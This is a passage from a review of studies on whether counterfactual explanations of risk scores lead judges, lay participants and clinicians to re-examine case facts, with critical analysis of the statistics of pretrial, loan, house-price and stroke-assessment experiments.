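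Jumps of that size can happen under New Jersey's matrix. A 30-year-old with a misdemeanor conviction, a past jail sentence, and one recent and one older missed hearing has 4 points for missed hearings and 4 for new arrests, and the recommendation is B. Another pending charge would add one point for missed hearings and three for new arrests, and the recommendation would become E.

The researchers had hoped that judges who saw this sensitivity would rely less on the tool. P4 might rely less on it, but said the jump would raise a concern that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". The defendant in the example would then face stricter conditions partly because of a charge that nobody has brought. Trusting a tool less doesn't necessarily improve a judge's decision, and in this case could make the decision worse.

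P4's other suggestion is closer to re-examination. The researchers had told each judge that counterfactuals could help them disregard features they considered unimportant. P4 wouldn't do this in general but could imagine doing so for a defendant who had missed hearings more than two years ago and had since been through treatment and turned their life around. If the explanation showed that the old missed hearings were decisive, P4 could adjust for them. P4 would do this in court, where lawyers can supply information about the defendant's background, but not when deciding on paper.

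An old missed hearing can be decisive, even though it adds only one point. A defendant with all 7 points for missed hearings has a score of 6, which always means "no release" in New Jersey's matrix. Without the old missed hearing, the score is 5, and a defendant with a new-arrest score of 4 would get a D. A judge who learned this would have a good reason to ask what happened at that hearing. But P4 was discussing an imagined case in response to the researchers' suggestion, and didn't use a counterfactual this way for any of the defendants in the study. The remarks led the researchers to propose that judges might do better with a tool that let them choose which changes to ask about.

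### Why the explanations had no effect

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains why judges found the counterfactuals confusing at first and irrelevant afterwards. Law students learn to ask whether a plaintiff would still have been harmed if the defendant had acted more reasonably, which lawyers call "but-for" causation. This reasoning changes what somebody did in the events before the court, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the defendant's history, which was already fixed at the time of the arrest.

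This is plausible, but one of the paper's examples counts against it. In many employment discrimination cases, the court asks whether a manager would have made the same decision if the employee had been of another race or gender. The court is imagining a change in one person's attributes to test another person's decision, much as a counterfactual explanation does to test a tool's output. Judges who handle such cases should find the format familiar. The study also had no comparison group without legal training, so it can't show whether judges are more prone to the misreading than people without that training.

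The way the researchers presented the counterfactuals could explain much of the misreading. The judges decided a case, saw a screen with different features, and then had to answer the same question about release conditions again. People normally assume that a question has a purpose, and repeating this one made little sense unless something about the defendant had changed. The comprehension questions may have added to the confusion, since they required the judges to imagine a changed defendant and give the resulting recommendation. A sentence such as "the tool relied on the two missed hearings, and with one fewer it would have recommended B" might be harder to misread than a list of altered features. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one display.

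The timing of the counterfactuals might explain the judges' indifference, which the display can't easily account for. The judges saw them only after weighing the case, announcing a decision and giving their reasons to a researcher, so changing course would have meant taking back what they had just said. This order makes it easy to attribute any revision to the explanation, but we learn less from it about courtrooms, where a judge would probably see the explanation together with the score and could use it to decide what to read next.

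The judges may also have had little use for being pointed to the features because they were already looking at them. P1 glanced at the scores but was more interested in the details, P2 relied mostly on the features and the case information, and P4 called the features the most important part of the report. The paper describes the judges' behaviour a little differently, reporting that they looked first at the type of charge and whether it was violent, then scanned the other features for anything odd, and otherwise moved on to the recommendation. Either way, reading a feature doesn't verify it. If a clerk has entered a missed hearing by mistake, the report will show it and the score will include it, so the two will agree.

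The judges couldn't verify anything in the study because the defendants were synthetic and had no court files. They also couldn't question a lawyer, the setting in which P4 could imagine using a counterfactual. The researchers could observe whether a judge asked a question or changed a decision, but not whether the judge would have opened a file in a real case. This is probably the study's most serious limitation on the question of re-examination.

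Some judges did describe habits that resemble a second look, but the score alone prompted them, without any explanation. P2 said that with a score of 1 or 6 they would accept the tool's assessment, but with a 3, 4 or 5 they would "start going back and looking at the individual risk factors". If P2 works this way, counterfactuals would add the most at the extremes, where P2 doesn't go back to the risk factors. The defendant with 7 points for missed hearings is such a case, because the score of 6 looks clear-cut but would be a 5 without a single old missed hearing.

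A counterfactual explanation can also fail to answer a judge's question. P8 disagreed with a new-arrest score of 2 for a young defendant with no criminal history. The score was 2 because anyone aged 22 or under gets 2 points. An older defendant would have scored 1, but under New Jersey's matrix both scores lead to an A, so age wouldn't appear in the explanation. A feature attribution would have answered P8's question by showing that the points came from age.

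### What thinking aloud can and cannot show

The think-aloud method is well suited to finding misreadings. If the researchers had only recorded decisions, they would have seen judges revise them after reading the counterfactuals and might have concluded that the explanations worked. They discovered the misreading because P8 asked which record to use and P2 asked which version of the defendant was correct.

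The small sample weakens the finding that judges were indifferent to the explanations more than the finding that they misread the display. If 69% of judges would misread it, there would be only about a 5% chance that all eight judges in a random sample would do so (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so eight out of eight is good evidence that most judges would misread it. Likewise, if 31% of judges would change a decision after understanding a counterfactual, there would be about a 5% chance that a random sample of eight would include none of them. The study therefore can't rule out that a sizeable minority would find the explanations useful. These eight also weren't a random sample, and judges who volunteer for a study of the PSA may be unusually interested in it.

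The judges' accounts of their reasons are harder to interpret. Yacoby and colleagues note that people are bad at describing their own thinking and tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them. Judges may also want to play down the tool's influence to protect their professional standing. Their accounts of the PSA varied. P7 claimed never to look at the recommendations in court and considered the tool invalid for domestic violence cases. P4 would usually defer to it when the difference was small, for the sake of consistency. P3 reported being asked at a training to follow it so that researchers could evaluate it. One of the paper's authors, who had attended that training, remembered a weaker message, that judges keep their discretion but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

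A randomised trial can measure influence without asking judges about it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, which randomised whether the judge saw the PSA for a given defendant. When judges didn't see the PSA, they imposed cash bail against its release recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they saw it. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended release without bail, judges released about 20% without seeing the recommendation and about 28% when they saw it. The PSA therefore affected decisions, though judges still overrode most of its release recommendations. A judge who claims to ignore the tool may be right, but the claim alone isn't enough to establish it.

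Judges' use of the tool also varies from place to place, and eight judges from two states can't represent that range. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports another randomised trial of the PSA, in which the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases and tended to be more lenient than the tool. In Utah, judges disagreed with the tool in more than half of all cases and were usually harsher.

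Neither trial included counterfactual explanations, and no follow-up with judges seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest later work is about judges' attitudes to risk scores in general. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about their resistance to a sentencing tool. Many of the judges came through referrals, and according to the paper, the sample probably contains too many who know such tools well. Such interviews can add to the known reasons judges give, but they can't show how often those reasons decide a case.

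The Utah courts would be a good place for a larger test. Judges there make the first release decision online and without a hearing, based on the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, sometimes the PSA, and any search they choose to run of the defendant's criminal history. Researchers could add a counterfactual explanation to a random half of the PSA reports and count how often judges run that search. The count would measure whether judges went back to the facts, without relying on what they say or whether they change their decisions.

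## Randomised online experiments with laypeople

Yacoby and colleagues had no comparison group of judges who saw only the risk score. Online experiments can easily include one, because researchers recruit hundreds of people and choose at random who sees an explanation. Researchers also use online experiments because courts often adopt risk tools as part of wider reforms, which makes the tool's own effect hard to isolate (*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, 2021).

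Four randomised online experiments have tested counterfactual explanations on laypeople. Overall, people decided about as well with counterfactuals as without them. In two of the experiments, there were signs that people did better with counterfactuals when the model was wrong, but neither experiment shows that this was because they re-examined the facts.

### Predicting crime before trial

For *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After removing people who failed attention checks or gave poor answers, they had 559 participants. Each read the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial.

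The risk score came from a model that the researchers had trained on six features: age, prior convictions, juvenile felony charges, juvenile misdemeanor charges, type of offense, and whether the charge was a felony. The profiles also gave race and gender, which the model didn't use. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, the model would rate the reoffender as riskier 68% of the time, which is about as good as the tools that courts use.

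One group saw only the profiles, and another saw the profiles and the risk score. Two groups also got three counterfactuals for each defendant, showing changes that would lower a high score to low risk or raise a lower score to high risk. "Diverse" counterfactuals could change any of the six features, while "selective" ones could change only age, prior convictions and the felony charge. The last two groups got feature attributions, one group for all the features and the other for only the strongest feature in each direction.

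To compare the groups, Ibrahim and colleagues gave every answer a prediction score of 1 − (f − o)², where f is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. Someone who answers 7 out of 10 gets 1 − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.91 if the defendant reoffends and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not. The gain for a group is the share of the distance between unaided people and the model that the group covers:

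gain = (group's average − unaided average) / (model's average − unaided average)

The model averaged 0.80, and the group with the unexplained risk score averaged 0.76. The paper doesn't report the unaided average, but the other figures imply it was about 0.71. The gain from the unexplained score was therefore (0.76 − 0.71) / (0.80 − 0.71) ≈ 0.56.

| What participants saw with the profile | Average prediction score | Gain |
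|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.71 | 0 |
| Risk score | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Risk score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Risk score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Risk score and all feature attributions | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Risk score and strongest attributions | 0.75 | 0.47 |

All the groups with explanations did significantly better than the unaided group, but none did significantly better than the group with the unexplained score. The gains also call for some caution, because someone who ignored the defendants and answered 5 every time would always score 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. That is a gain of about 0.44, practically the same as that of the group with diverse counterfactuals.

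The other main measure, influence, concerns how far an answer moves towards the model:

influence = (participant's answer − unaided average for that defendant) / (model's answer − unaided average for that defendant)

Suppose unaided people put a defendant's risk at 40% on average and the model predicts 70%. A participant who answers 55% has an influence of (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.5, which the researchers interpret as giving equal weight to the model and to one's own initial prediction. But participants gave only one answer per defendant, so the "initial prediction" in the formula is an average of other people's answers. The influence would be 0.5 whether the participant reached 55% by averaging their own estimate and the model's without much thought, by rereading the profile and deciding that the defendant's youth should count for more, or by holding that view from the start.

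### Better answers where the model was wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where the model had rated someone high risk who didn't reoffend, or lower risk who did. Of the groups given explanations, only the one shown diverse counterfactuals did significantly better in these cases than the group shown the unexplained score.

This group was also the only one whose members judged the model's accuracy correctly. Participants saw different defendants, so the model was more accurate for some participants than for others. In the final survey, participants shown diverse counterfactuals tended to rate the model as more accurate when it had been more accurate for them. In the other groups, ratings had no significant relationship to the model's actual accuracy. But participants in every group, including those shown the unexplained score, followed the model more when it was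 more accurate for them.

These are the most encouraging results for counterfactuals in the experiment, but they could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation with the unexplained score, each at the 5% significance level. If no explanation had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would come out significant about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The researchers also tested five aspects of reliability in five groups and several measures of fairness, confidence and accountability, and they report no correction for the number of tests.

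If the effect is real, it may only mean that people gave the model less weight. Take the defendant with an unaided average of 40% and a model prediction of 70%, and compare two groups that answer 55% and 50%:

| Average answer | Prediction score if the defendant doesn't reoffend | Prediction score if the defendant reoffends |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A group that follows the model less does better where the model is wrong and worse where it is right. The group shown diverse counterfactuals fits this pattern, since it answered better where the model was wrong but gained less overall, though the overall difference wasn't significant. The average influence in each group would help test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

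The results on race suggest one reason participants may have departed from the model. In every group, they lowered its scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.15 points among those who saw the score without an explanation and 0.59, the largest of any group, among those who saw diverse counterfactuals. One participant assumed the algorithm would be racist and "tended to downgrade its risk scores of African-American subjects". For most participants, the model wrongly rated black defendants as high risk at least as often as white ones, so lowering its scores for black defendants would have corrected some of its errors. Participants could do this without reconsidering anything else in the profile.

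The researchers write that the error result indicates that some explanations could "legitimize or disguise" inaccurate and unfair predictions. This is puzzling, because if diverse counterfactuals had disguised the model's errors, people should have done worse on those cases, but they did better. Perhaps the researchers meant the other explanations, but those merely failed to help.

### How participants used the counterfactuals

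Some participants described how they used the explanations. One kept forgetting about age until an explanation mentioned it, and then changed the score. This is re-examination in the sense that the participant gave a feature a different weight, but the wording suggests that they had seen feature attributions rather than counterfactual explanations.

Another participant lowered the prediction for defendants who were close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. That could be a reasonable judgment about age, or it could mistakenly discount a borderline score twice. A third participant objected that the algorithm would have given a lower score to someone with more juvenile misdemeanor charges. This oddity is a good reason to trust the model less, but the participant hadn't learned anything new about the defendant.

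Participants criticised counterfactuals more often and more specifically than feature attributions. One complained that counterfactuals showed what would have changed the algorithm's answer, "but not why it decided the way it did". Another found the changes extreme and wrote, "None of them seemed really appropriate so I started ignoring them". Participants rated the selective counterfactuals as the least useful explanation, at 2.85 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.21. Some disagreed with their emphasis on age, even though participants often named age as an important factor.

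The complaints about extreme changes are understandable, because the researchers generated the examples at random with DiCE, the software that Mothilal and colleagues developed. Ages could be anything from 18 to 96, so a counterfactual for a 20-year-old might well describe a pensioner. A judge learns little from hearing that such a different person would have had a different score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-chosen counterfactuals. Participants also could not ask for a better example, whereas those in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) could edit a defendant's profile themselves.

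### Recording a first answer

Researchers can avoid one weakness of the influence measure by asking people for their own prediction before showing them the model's. Wang and Yin did this in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), where 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years and 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first topic than the second.

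For each of 32 cases, participants made an initial prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one. Some participants got no explanation, and the rest got one of four kinds: each feature's overall importance to the model, each feature's contribution in that case, similar past cases, or a counterfactual.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations help people understand the model, notice when it is uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it. Calibrated trust means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. On the recidivism task, feature contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations, while counterfactuals didn't seem to help people calibrate their trust. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these aims.

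This is a more direct test than the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, because it shows whether a given person moved towards the model. Having to commit to an answer may have made participants think harder, as in the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. The group without explanations also had to commit, so this can't account for differences between the groups. But if people had already considered the profile carefully, there may have been less for the explanations to add.

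A first answer also can't reveal much when the person already agrees with the model, since most people will then repeat it. If a participant and the model are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors and only two possible answers, they will make the same mistake in 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12% of cases, which is more than a third of the model's errors. The theoretical arguments suggested that wrong entries are easiest to overlook when the person and the model agree, so it would be useful to know whether a counterfactual ever leads someone to abandon an answer that matches the model's. Neither copying the model nor sticking to one's first opinion could produce such a change. It wouldn't prove that the person had re-examined the case, since people also change answers carelessly, but more such changes with counterfactuals than without would be a promising sign.

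The difference between the tasks is relevant to judges, who know more about defendants than the public does. But the participants who did the recidivism task were not experts, though they tended to feel that they knew more about crime than about trees. If feature contributions help people with some relevant knowledge, they might help a judge more than a layperson, but the experiment gives no similar reason to expect counterfactuals to help judges.

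### Loan applications

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected loan applications. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without it, earning a £0.12 bonus for each correct decision. One group saw only the applicant's details. Another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence, and its accuracy in earlier tests. The other four groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation each: similar applicants, feature attributions, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals from DiCE with the changed values highlighted.

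The researchers told participants that the AI was about 83% accurate, but chose applications on which it was right only five times out of eight. Among the people who saw its predictions, agreement with the AI depended heavily on its stated confidence:

| AI's prediction | Number of applications | Average agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% |
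| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% |

These figures mean that people agreed with 77% of the wrong predictions and only 69% of the right ones. The wrong predictions presumably looked plausible, so people might have made many of the same mistakes unaided.

The paper's main analysis doesn't establish the abstract's claim that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. The p-value for counterfactuals was 0.0149, above the 0.01 threshold that the researchers had set to account for multiple tests, and direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences.

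A later exploratory analysis separates the applications on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. In the regression for accuracy, counterfactuals have an effect of 0.87 in log-odds, with −0.84 added when the AI was right. If the first effect refers to the applications where the AI was wrong, as it usually would in this kind of model, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision on those applications by e^0.87 ≈ 2.4. On the applications where the AI was right, the effect was 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, which is close to zero.

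Cau and Spano instead conclude that counterfactuals made people rely more on correct predictions, because the corresponding regression for reliance adds 0.98 when the AI was right. But when the AI is right, agreeing with it is the correct decision, so reliance can't rise while accuracy stays the same. The 0.98 means only that the effect of counterfactuals on agreement was more positive for correct predictions than for wrong ones. This would also be true if counterfactuals made people reject more of the wrong predictions and had no effect on the correct ones.

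On this reading, the result resembles the error result from Ibrahim and colleagues, and is more favourable to counterfactuals because people didn't do worse elsewhere. Showing people similar applicants had no measurable effect, even though the display looked almost identical, with three other applicants and the differences highlighted. If the benefit is real, it probably comes from the content of the counterfactuals and not just from having a table to look at.

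The evidence is still thin because the researchers did this analysis after testing their main hypotheses, each group had about 48 people, and everyone judged the same three applications on which the AI was wrong. Much of the effect could be due to just one of these applications if its counterfactuals happened to point towards the correct decision. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions. Of those who commented on the counterfactuals, six found them helpful and six found them unclear or untrustworthy.

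### Which information people ranked first

Cau and Spano also asked participants who were given explanations to rank three things by their importance to the decision. These participants put the applicant's details first, the explanation second, and the information about the AI third.

The ranking covers all 192 people who received any of the four kinds of explanation, and the paper gives no separate ranking for counterfactuals. So although the ranking seems to contradict the idea that people ignore explanations, people may have valued attributions or rules and paid little attention to counterfactuals.

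The ranking is also hard to reconcile with another analysis in the same paper. People ranked the information about the AI above the explanation when the AI's confidence was high, and the two didn't differ significantly when it was low. Every application fell into one of these categories, so it is unclear how the explanation could rank higher overall. People followed confident predictions much more often, which suggests that confidence influenced them whatever they said about its importance.

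A high ranking for the applicant's details isn't evidence that participants reread them either. Everyone has to read them at least once to judge an application, and the ranking doesn't distinguish reading them before the explanation from going back to them afterwards.

### People who enjoy thinking

Some people may be more willing than others to take a second look. Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought *need for cognition*. Cau and Spano measured it with six statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", which participants rated from 1 to 5. They split participants at the median score of 3.5 into a low group of 143 and a high group of 145.

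If people decide whether checking is worth the effort, those who enjoy thinking should check more often, because they mind the effort less, and so gain more from explanations. Cau and Spano expected participants who enjoy thinking more to be more accurate with explanations and to find the decisions easier than those who enjoy it less, but found no significant difference in accuracy or perceived difficulty. Both groups also ranked the three kinds of information in the same order.

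Earlier results had been mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition generally did better in their experiment on meals, while Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign in their maze tasks that this trait changed the effect of explanations on over-reliance. Cau and Spano suggest that loan applications with eleven features may be difficult enough to hide such differences. Dividing people at the median also discards a lot of information, because it treats someone just above 3.5 like someone at 5, but Cau and Spano still found no such differences when they repeated the analysis with the full scale.

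Cau and Spano's reanalysis in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025) suggests a more complicated relationship. They combined data from the loan experiment and an experiment on job applications, and looked at cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Compared with general summaries of the model, feature attributions made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the AI's mistake and people with a high need for cognition more likely to copy it. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking more easily convince themselves that a detailed but wrong explanation is right. However, the result is based on only 133 decisions, with a p-value of 0.041, and the researchers left the counterfactual group out of the analysis.

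### Single points and intervals

A counterfactual normally gives one alternative value for each feature it changes, such as a living area of 95 square metres instead of 110. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values that would change the result, such as 90 to 97 square metres. Some plain-language explanations already do this, such as "aged 23 or over" rather than "aged 23" for the invented defendant aged 22. A range makes it clearer that the exact figure doesn't matter, particularly when several features change at once.

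Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two formats with 236 people who estimated house prices in the Netherlands. The conditions were no explanation, feature attributions, single-point counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would lower the AI's estimate by 50,000. The explanations appeared as sentences, tables or pictures, depending on the participant, so that the results wouldn't depend on one display.

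The experiment had three stages. For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate with any explanation, gave their own estimate, and then learned the true price. For the next 20, they estimated both the true price and the AI's answer before seeing the price, the answer or any explanation. For the last 30, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Larger errors lowered their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

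| Group | Effect on error for the first 20 houses | p-value | Average time for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 1,416 seconds |
| Feature attributions | −0.097 | 0.163 | 1,516 seconds |
| Single-point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 | 1,503 seconds |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 | 1,485 seconds |

Negative effects mean smaller errors than in the group without explanations. Only the interval counterfactuals had a significant effect, but the estimate for single points was not much smaller, and the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but the data are consistent with intervals being slightly better or with both formats helping equally. At the second stage, none of the groups with explanations predicted the AI's answer significantly better than the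 group without them.

At the third stage, people who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. Single points again made no significant difference. These choices are weak evidence about re-examination, because participants saw neither the AI's estimate nor an explanation while choosing and had to rely on their earlier impression of the AI. The result is closer to the prediction that explanations increase trust in a tool even when people don't check the case in hand. The extra trust was probably useful here, as people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether people with intervals would also have trusted a bad model.

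For half of the last 30 houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features. On those houses, every group chose the AI more than half of the time, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Participants apparently thought the missing information was a bigger problem for themselves than for the AI, though it could also have been a reason to doubt the AI.

The completion times are the only evidence in these four experiments about how long people spent on explanations, and they are indirect. The differences between the groups weren't significant (p = 0.0699). Even if the differences were real, people with single-point counterfactuals took only 87 seconds longer than people with no explanation, or about two extra seconds for each of the 40 explanations they saw (20 with the first houses and 20 as feedback). That is hardly enough time to read a counterfactual with several changes and then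 go back to the details of the house. However, total time can't rule out that some people saved time elsewhere, for instance by thinking less about the price because the explanation had helped them.

### Decisions as evidence of re-examination

Participants in these experiments couldn't check whether the facts in a profile were correct, because they had no court file, payslip or house survey to compare it with. They could only question whether a feature should count and how much. The experiments therefore can't show how counterfactuals affect the detection of errors in a record, which is where the theoretical case for them is strongest.

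The researchers instead counted a prediction as wrong if it didn't match what happened later. If a defendant with a 30% chance of reoffending does reoffend, the low score counts as an error, even though every fact in the profile was correct and 30% was a good estimate. A participant couldn't detect this error by rereading the profile carefully. Participants can do better on such cases without finding a mistake, either by using knowledge that the model lacks or by giving less extreme answers.

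Researchers can still detect changes in weight if they analyse decisions feature by feature. They could compare two sets of defendants with similar profiles and the same risk scores, where the counterfactual changes the number of prior convictions in one set and the charge in the other. If counterfactuals make people reconsider the feature that is changed, answers in the first set should depend more, or less, on prior convictions than answers in the second. A general distrust of the model wouldn't produce that pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues have put datasets from their experiment online in a repository called *aamas23 factual counterfactual explanations*, including the age, prior convictions and charges of all 300 defendants. Researchers could try this analysis on the participants' 16,770 predictions if they can also recover which counterfactuals each participant saw.

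If people gave a feature a different weight after seeing an explanation, it would still be unclear whether they had gone back to the profile or merely taken a hint from the explanation. When decisions don't change, it is unclear whether people considered the explanation and rejected it or never read it. Spillner and colleagues at first assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, and dropped this assumption only when their data contradicted it. Online experimenters could avoid both problems by hiding each feature behind a button that participants have to click. If participants who read that the number of prior convictions was decisive reopened that entry more often than those who saw only the score, the clicks would record a second look whether or not the decision changed.

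## Experiments with doctors, nurses and therapists

Clinicians usually have their own opinion about which facts in a patient's record matter. Researchers can ask for that opinion, show an explanation, and see whether the opinion changes. When Brown and colleagues did this with 39 nurses and physicians, counterfactuals changed fewer opinions than feature attributions did. In a smaller experiment with stroke therapists and students, counterfactuals led participants to reject more of a model's wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones.

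### Re-ranking the warning signs

The participants in the ranking study worked in critical care and hospital medicine at two American university hospitals. For each of five high-risk patients, they read a table of measurements over time and ranked the five main warning signs. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each. The explanations were a counterfactual, a feature attribution, and a rule listing conditions that together were enough for the high-risk label, for example a heart rate above 92 combined with fast breathing, extra oxygen and raised lactate.

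| Explanation | Average number of features or conditions shown | Average number of ranking changes | Self-reported influence (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 5.6 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Rule | 3.8 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Counterfactual | 3.8 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Brown and colleagues found that attributions led to 0.31 more changes than counterfactuals (p = 0.005), after adjusting for the order of the explanations, the patient and the participants' backgrounds. In the final questionnaire, participants agreed on average that attributions had influenced their view of which features mattered. Their average answers for counterfactuals and rules did not differ significantly from neutral.

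Clinicians left their ranking unchanged after at least two-thirds of the counterfactuals, assuming a ranking of five features can have at most five changes. The average number of changes was 0.54, with a standard deviation of 1.17, so a few large revisions must account for much of the average. Given these figures, at most 32% of counterfactuals led to any change, which would happen if 26% led to one change and 6% led to five.

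Attributions may have done better than counterfactuals more because they were longer than because of the type of explanation. Per feature shown, both led to about 0.14 changes (0.81 / 5.6 for attributions and 0.54 / 3.8 for counterfactuals). The researchers also made sure that each attribution included every feature in the same patient's counterfactual, so participants who saw the attribution first found no new features in the counterfactual, while those who saw the counterfactual first could still find new ones in the attribution. Randomising the order doesn't remove this advantage for attributions.

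Participants made fewer changes after later explanations, and fewer for the other four patients than for the first. The survey filled in each new ranking with the participant's previous one and counted changes from there, so by the third explanation people may already have made all the changes they wanted. By the second patient, they also had some idea which features the model tended to use. Or they may have stopped reading closely. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a similar problem with arguments against an AI's answer. The arguments reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when people saw them only at moments of high trust, but helped less when they appeared every time. A nurse who gets alerts on every shift would probably respond more like the participants did to the fifth patient than to the first.

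### Why a new ranking is not yet a check

The ranking study comes closer to measuring re-examination than the experiments with laypeople, because it records whether clinicians weighted features differently. But all five patients were at high risk, and the participants knew that the model had flagged them. The question was which features indicated the danger, so nobody had to consider whether the alert was wrong.

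The number of changes also doesn't show their direction. One physician might move supplied oxygen up the list because it appeared in the counterfactual, and another might move it down because the model seemed to give it too much weight. Both would count as influenced, though the first may only have deferred to the model.

The measure also misses some checks. A nurse might read that breathing rate was decisive, go back to the table, and confirm that it belongs in second place. The nurse has then re-examined a feature, but the number of changes is zero. Keeping the ranking also took no effort, because the survey had already filled it in. Participants could reopen the patient's table while viewing an explanation. The number of times they did so would have been a better measure, but the paper doesn't report it.

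The researchers created the synthetic patients by taking real cases and altering a tenth of the readings in a tenth of the features so that the risk went up, which came close to planting errors in the records. On a ward, a second look should catch a false reading that raises a patient's risk. These alterations may have been too subtle to notice, since an expert had confirmed that the cases looked realistic. The survey also didn't ask about suspicious readings. A future study could use more obvious errors and ask whether any readings looked suspicious.

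Of the 23 participants who wrote comments about counterfactuals, 15 were negative and 4 positive, while 15 of the 24 comments on attributions were positive. But of the 18 participants who wanted several types of explanation together, 15 included counterfactuals and 15 included attributions. Some clinicians seem to find counterfactuals useful alongside other explanations but not as the main one.

### Stroke therapists and wrong advice

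Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested how people respond when the model is wrong, which the ranking study did not. Seven therapists with an average of almost 13 years' experience and ten students with no experience watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated, for example by leaning the trunk.

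Each participant rated eight videos with each of two displays. Both displays showed the model's rating and a chart of the three features that most influenced that rating, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. One display also described counterfactuals in words, for example that the rating would drop from full to limited movement if two joint-angle measurements fell to 0.65 and 0.19. For each display, the researchers chose three videos that the model rated correctly and five that it rated incorrectly. Participants first rated each video without the AI, then saw its output and gave a final rating.

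In this setup, participants could re-examine the evidence behind the rating, because they had the video. With counterfactuals, they took an average of 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. They may have spent the extra 18 seconds watching the patient again, or just reading the additional text. One therapist complained that counterfactuals "take more effort to complete the assessment".

Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which runs to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. On the videos where the model was wrong, participants did worse after seeing its output than in their own first ratings:

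| Change in F1 score from first to final rating, model wrong | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Feature chart only | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Feature chart and counterfactuals | −2.8 | −14.0 |

The counterfactuals limited the damage, but people's ratings were no better than those they had given unaided. If participants had gone back to the video and noticed things they had missed, their ratings would probably have improved somewhat.

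A comparison of the final decisions is more favourable to counterfactuals. With them, participants accepted 39 fewer of the model's 85 wrong outputs. They also accepted 10 fewer of its 51 right outputs, so the net gain was 29 correct decisions out of 136, or 21%. (The paper's abstract describes this 21% as the reduction in over-reliance, which was in fact larger.)

A gain that large is hard to reconcile with the small difference in F1 scores, particularly for the students. The F1 changes compare a person's first and final ratings with the same display, whereas the counts compare final ratings between displays. If the two sets of videos differed in difficulty, the counts could differ even if the explanations had no effect. The F1 changes are therefore probably the more reliable measure of the counterfactuals' effect.

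### Scrutiny or general doubt

Lee and Chew conclude that counterfactuals made people review the AI's output more analytically. But as in the experiments with laypeople, participants may just have given the model less weight. One test is whether they still accepted most of the AI's correct outputs, which we would expect from scrutiny but not from general doubt.

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Students |
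|---|---|---|
| Fall in acceptance of wrong outputs | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 28 of 50 (56 points) |
| Fall in acceptance of right outputs | 6 of 21 (29 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) |

By this test, the therapists showed general doubt and the students showed scrutiny. This would be odd, since the therapists were the ones who knew what to look for. But the numbers for the therapists are very small. Each saw only three right outputs per display, so two therapists who distrusted every output could account for all six rejections. The "right" answers also came from a single expert, and experienced therapists may have had good reasons to disagree.

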